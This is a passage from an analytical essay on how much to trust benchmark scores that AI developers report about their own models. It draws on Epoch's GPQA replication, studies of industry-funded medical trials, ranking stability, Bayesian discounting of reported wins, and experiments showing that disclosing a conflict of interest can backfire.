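| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
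| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. But each comparison could reliably detect only a large exaggeration. The standard error was 2.7 points, so Epoch would have missed a 3-point exaggeration about 80% of the time. A developer would have had to add about 7.6 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of noticing.

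Combining the eight models makes the test more sensitive. Six of the differences are positive, and the average is about 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for that average is about −1.2 to +2.5, which makes an average exaggeration of five points very unlikely but is consistent with one of two points.

Mistral's score arguably doesn't belong in the comparison, because the company hadn't published one and Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without it, the average difference is 1.1 points. Epoch's standard errors probably also overstate the noise. They seem to include the luck of which questions are on the test, but both sides used the same questions, so most of that luck cancels out. Estimating the noise from the spread of the seven remaining differences gives a range of about 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average, which would mean a small but real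 excess. But dropping a result after seeing the data is a form of selective reporting, so this is only weak evidence. Better prompts could also raise a score by a point without any dishonesty.

Epoch's method can expose an invented score, or one that a developer got by voting among many answers, but not a problem that affects both the developer's run and Epoch's. If a model had memorised the answers to GPQA, its score would be too high whoever ran the test. A company whose model did badly on GPQA could also have advertised its score on a different benchmark.

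### Biased results from well-run trials

In medicine, sponsors get favourable results even when their trials look sound. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

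| Feature of the study | How common in industry-funded studies, relative to others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 |

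If 60% of independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of industry-funded ones did. Yet the industry-funded studies did no worse on the standard quality checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and how many they lost track of, and they did better at blinding. Cochrane concludes that these checks don't detect an industry bias that exists.

Some of the gap may not be bias, since a company can choose not to fund trials of products it expects to fail. But this selection can't explain the contradictory schizophrenia trials that Heres and colleagues found.

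More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Who analysed the data mattered less. Results were favourable in 93% of trials with only company analysts and 87% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages may all be unusually high because successful trials attract more citations.

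Reviews of other people's research can also favour the sponsor. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias by the standard checks, so the checks didn't distinguish the two groups. The difference in results is large, but only four of the reviews were industry-funded.

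The GPQA comparison and the Cochrane review suggest that interested parties gain more from designing and reporting a test than from falsifying its measurements. Epoch kept the test the same and found differences of about a point, while the sponsors in the Cochrane review could choose the design and had a clear advantage. The evidence about reporting is more mixed. Industry-funded studies did no worse on the standard check for selective reporting, but that check covers outcomes missing from a study, not whole trials that went unpublished. These studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, so it is safer to rely on the tables than on the summary.

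This pattern probably depends on how easily someone else can repeat the measurement. Anyone with access to a model can rerun GPQA on it. The pollution auditors in Gujarat did report false measurements, and under the old system hardly anyone repeated their tests.

### When the order of models survives

A reader who doubts how high a benchmark's scores are may still be able to trust its ranking of the models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues this in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he nonetheless considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable.

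His best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching the standard dataset, ImageNet, in size but making it as different as possible otherwise. When they trained the main image-recognition designs of the 2010s on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, by contrast, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

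Rankings of language models can be stable too. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models that convert text into numbers for searching and sorting. Their rankings on two collections of real texts were nearly the same (correlation 0.958), and their ranking on a collection of artificial texts was similar. In the GPQA comparison, the eight models finish in the same order in both columns, although luck must have helped keep DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 in order, since their published scores differ by only 0.4 points.

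Hardt warns that rankings of language models are less reliable than those from the ImageNet period, because outsiders don't know what each model was trained on. A weaker model may score higher because it had more training for the test. He suggests giving every model the same training for the test before scoring it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs no separate training data. Two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, initially ranked the models differently, but their rankings became much more alike once every model had been prepared in the same way.

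Test conditions can also change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, a public collection of results for language models. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others. Those four required answers in an exact format, and HELM's tests included worked examples for the models to see first, but Desai and colleagues' tests didn't.

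A stable ranking on benchmarks may still be a poor guide to practical use. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on the practical tasks those tests are supposed to predict. A typical model moved six or seven places, and the top three were often different. Most of the models were from 2022 to 2024, so newer ones might behave differently.

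Even from a correct ranking, a buyer can't tell whether the best model is good enough. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes relative scores, which show developers whether they are improving, from absolute scores, which people need when deciding whether a system is safe to use. For example, a hospital can't learn from a model's leaderboard rank how often the model misses a dangerous drug interaction.

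### When the test-maker is also a contestant

If model A is better than model B, it will finish ahead, apart from random error, as long as

ability of A − ability of B > bias in favour of B − bias in favour of A

An image dataset that is too easy raises every model's score by a similar amount, so the errors nearly cancel when two models are compared. A test-maker with its own model in the comparison has a reason to raise that model's score more than the others'. Hardt's evidence is therefore a good reason to trust a test's ranking of models when the test-maker isn't competing, but a much weaker one when it is.

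When a company ranks its own model against competitors, the large gaps and the order of the competitors can still be informative. Suppose it reports 82% for its own model and 78%, 70% and 61% for three competitors. If its choices about the test could have been worth up to 6 points to its own model, its 4-point lead over the nearest competitor is weak evidence that its model is better, but its 12-point lead over the next one probably reflects a real difference. The order of the three competitors is also fairly good evidence, because the company gains less from changing it. The 78% is the least trustworthy of the competitors' scores, since the company would benefit most from lowering its nearest competitor's score.

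Large leads are becoming less common at the top. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used Arena data and found that the leading group of models is increasingly crowded, so a smaller bias can change the order. They also found that developers still have their own strengths in particular categories, so the choice of categories is one source of such bias.

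How a leaderboard combines its tasks affects how easily a developer can reach first place by training a model on them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a model would have to train on to rank first, assuming that training on a task makes it the best at that task and changes nothing else. Among 4,507 models tested on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the median model would need to train on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages scores, and 22 if it averages the share of competitors that each model beats.

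Counting how many competitors a model beats is harder to exploit because leading a task by 40 points earns no more credit than leading by one. But these figures are for a typical model, and a model already near the top would usually need to train on fewer tasks. A contestant that owns the leaderboard can also choose the averaging method.

### How much a reported win should count

Suppose a company reports that its model beat a competitor's, and a reader had thought that either model was equally likely to be better. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence that the company's model is better should now be

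a / (a + b)

where a is the chance that the company would report a win if its model were better, and b is the chance that it would report one if its model were not. Let a be 95%. In a fair test, random error might make b about 10%, and the reader's confidence is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. If the company can choose the tasks, the settings or the best of several runs, b might rise to 60%. The same reported win then justifies only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%.

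| Chance of a reported win if the company's model isn't better (b) | Confidence in the company's model after it reports a win | Confidence in the competitor's model after the company reports a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 30% | 76% | 93% |
| 60% | 61% | 89% |
| 90% | 51% | 67% |

A bias that makes a company's reported wins nearly worthless as evidence weakens its reported losses much less. With b at 60%, a reader can be 89% confident that the competitor's model is better after the company reports a loss, which is why Claude's first place on OpenAI's GDPval was good evidence about the ranking. This figure assumes the company would be equally willing to publish a loss whichever model was better.

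Readers seldom know b, but they can estimate it roughly from past results. In the schizophrenia trials, the sponsor's drug won in 90% of the abstracts. If the sponsor had the better drug half the time and won 95% of those comparisons, it must have won 85% of the others. A reported win would then raise a reader's confidence that the sponsor's drug was better from 50% to only 53%.

More wins raise confidence if they are independent. With b at 60%, five independent wins raise it to 91%, about the same as one win on a fair test would. Five wins on one company's own tests raise it less, because the same slanted choice could have produced all of them.

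### Is it unfair to discount a source?

Readers have reason to discount a developer's score because of its stake in the result, since they can't check every step themselves. If they could, discounting the score for that reason would be an ad hominem fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an argument because of who makes it. For example, when a company publishes a mathematical proof and a computer verifies it, the company's interest in the theorem is irrelevant.

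A developer's benchmark score is like a witness's testimony, because readers usually can't see how many versions the developer tried or which tests it left out, and have to rely on its account. For the same reason, courts let lawyers ask whether a witness gains from the verdict. In the Bayesian calculation, the stake matters only through its effect on b, the chance that the developer would report a win if it did not have the better model.

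Some critics go too far, because a stake in the result doesn't mean that the score is false. Even with b at 60%, a reported win should make a reader somewhat more confident. A stake doesn't mean that anyone was dishonest either. Cain points out in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on conflicts of interest, that an expert can give biased advice in good faith.

Readers should also discount an interested party's claims less when more of the evidence is public. The Cohere researchers' criticism of Chatbot Arena, for example, rests largely on published votes. Readers should apply the same discount to a critic with a stake as to a developer with one.

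### When a selected result is better than a random one

Grossman and Milgrom's argument that readers can infer bad results from silence fails when readers don't know how many results exist. If they do know, a selected result can be more useful than a random one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen study this in *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), where a person obtains k results and shows only the highest to an evaluator who knows k and allows for the selection.

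Let F(x) be the probability that a single error is below x. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that increasing k helps the evaluator if −log F is log-concave (its logarithm curves downward) and harms the evaluator if −log F is log-convex (its logarithm curves upward). Increasing k therefore helps the evaluator when errors are normal, but harms the evaluator when they are exponential, which gives them a thicker upper tail.

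The table shows how much error remains in a score after the reader subtracts the average effect of selection. The error has a standard deviation of 1 before the subtraction, and the remaining error is also given as a standard deviation.

| Results obtained | Normal errors: amount to subtract | Normal errors: remaining error | Exponential errors: amount to subtract | Exponential errors: remaining error |
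|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 1.93 | 1.24 |

The highest of ten normal errors is nearly always about the same size, so a reader can remove most of it by subtracting its average value. That subtraction leaves a lot of uncertainty when the errors are exponential, because the highest of ten is then sometimes far larger than average. Publishing all ten results would be better in both cases, since their average would have an error of only 0.32.

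Random error in a long test is close to normal, so a reader who knows that a developer ran the same model ten times and published the best score learns at least as much as from one ordinary run. This is no longer true if the reader doesn't know the number of runs. In the earlier example, where half of all developers published the best of ten scores and the rest ran the test once, subtracting the average inflation leaves an error of 1.12, which is larger than the error of a single honest run. Publishing the best score also makes it less informative if leaked answers cause a few very large errors.

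People may not make these corrections even when they could. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier version of the model. Participants who played researchers selected their data much as the theory predicted, but those who played evaluators departed significantly from it, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

### Why disclosing a stake may not help

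Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people who know about a conflict of interest will correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make matters worse. In an experiment with 147 students, some estimated the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, while others acted as advisers and could examine the jar closely.

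Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested $20.16 if the other students didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if they did. But the other students tended to undervalue the coins, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought their estimates closer to the true value.

A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses near the university. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each client kept the same adviser for all four and earned more for accurate estimates.

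| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Client's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Client's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Clients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $14,000 more than those who didn't, but their advisers had raised it by about $19,000. The difference between the two groups' estimates could be due to chance, but disclosure still cut the clients' pay by more than a third, which was statistically significant.

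Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more when clients have been warned because they expect clients to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading them. Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the American population that was 50% too high or too low, along with similar figures for other questions. Warning some students that the figures came from a person who wanted high answers, or low ones, had no significant effect on their answers.

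A developer has less freedom than these advisers, who could write down any number they liked, and it has a reputation to protect, so disclosure may cause less extra exaggeration in benchmarks than it did with the houses. But readers of benchmarks have the same difficulty as the clients, because knowing that a company paid for a test doesn't tell them how many points to subtract.

Cain expects disclosure to work better for people who know how much to discount, such as experienced institutional investors. Test-makers can help other readers correct the score by publishing the number of runs, the settings for each model, the share of questions they discarded and similar details.
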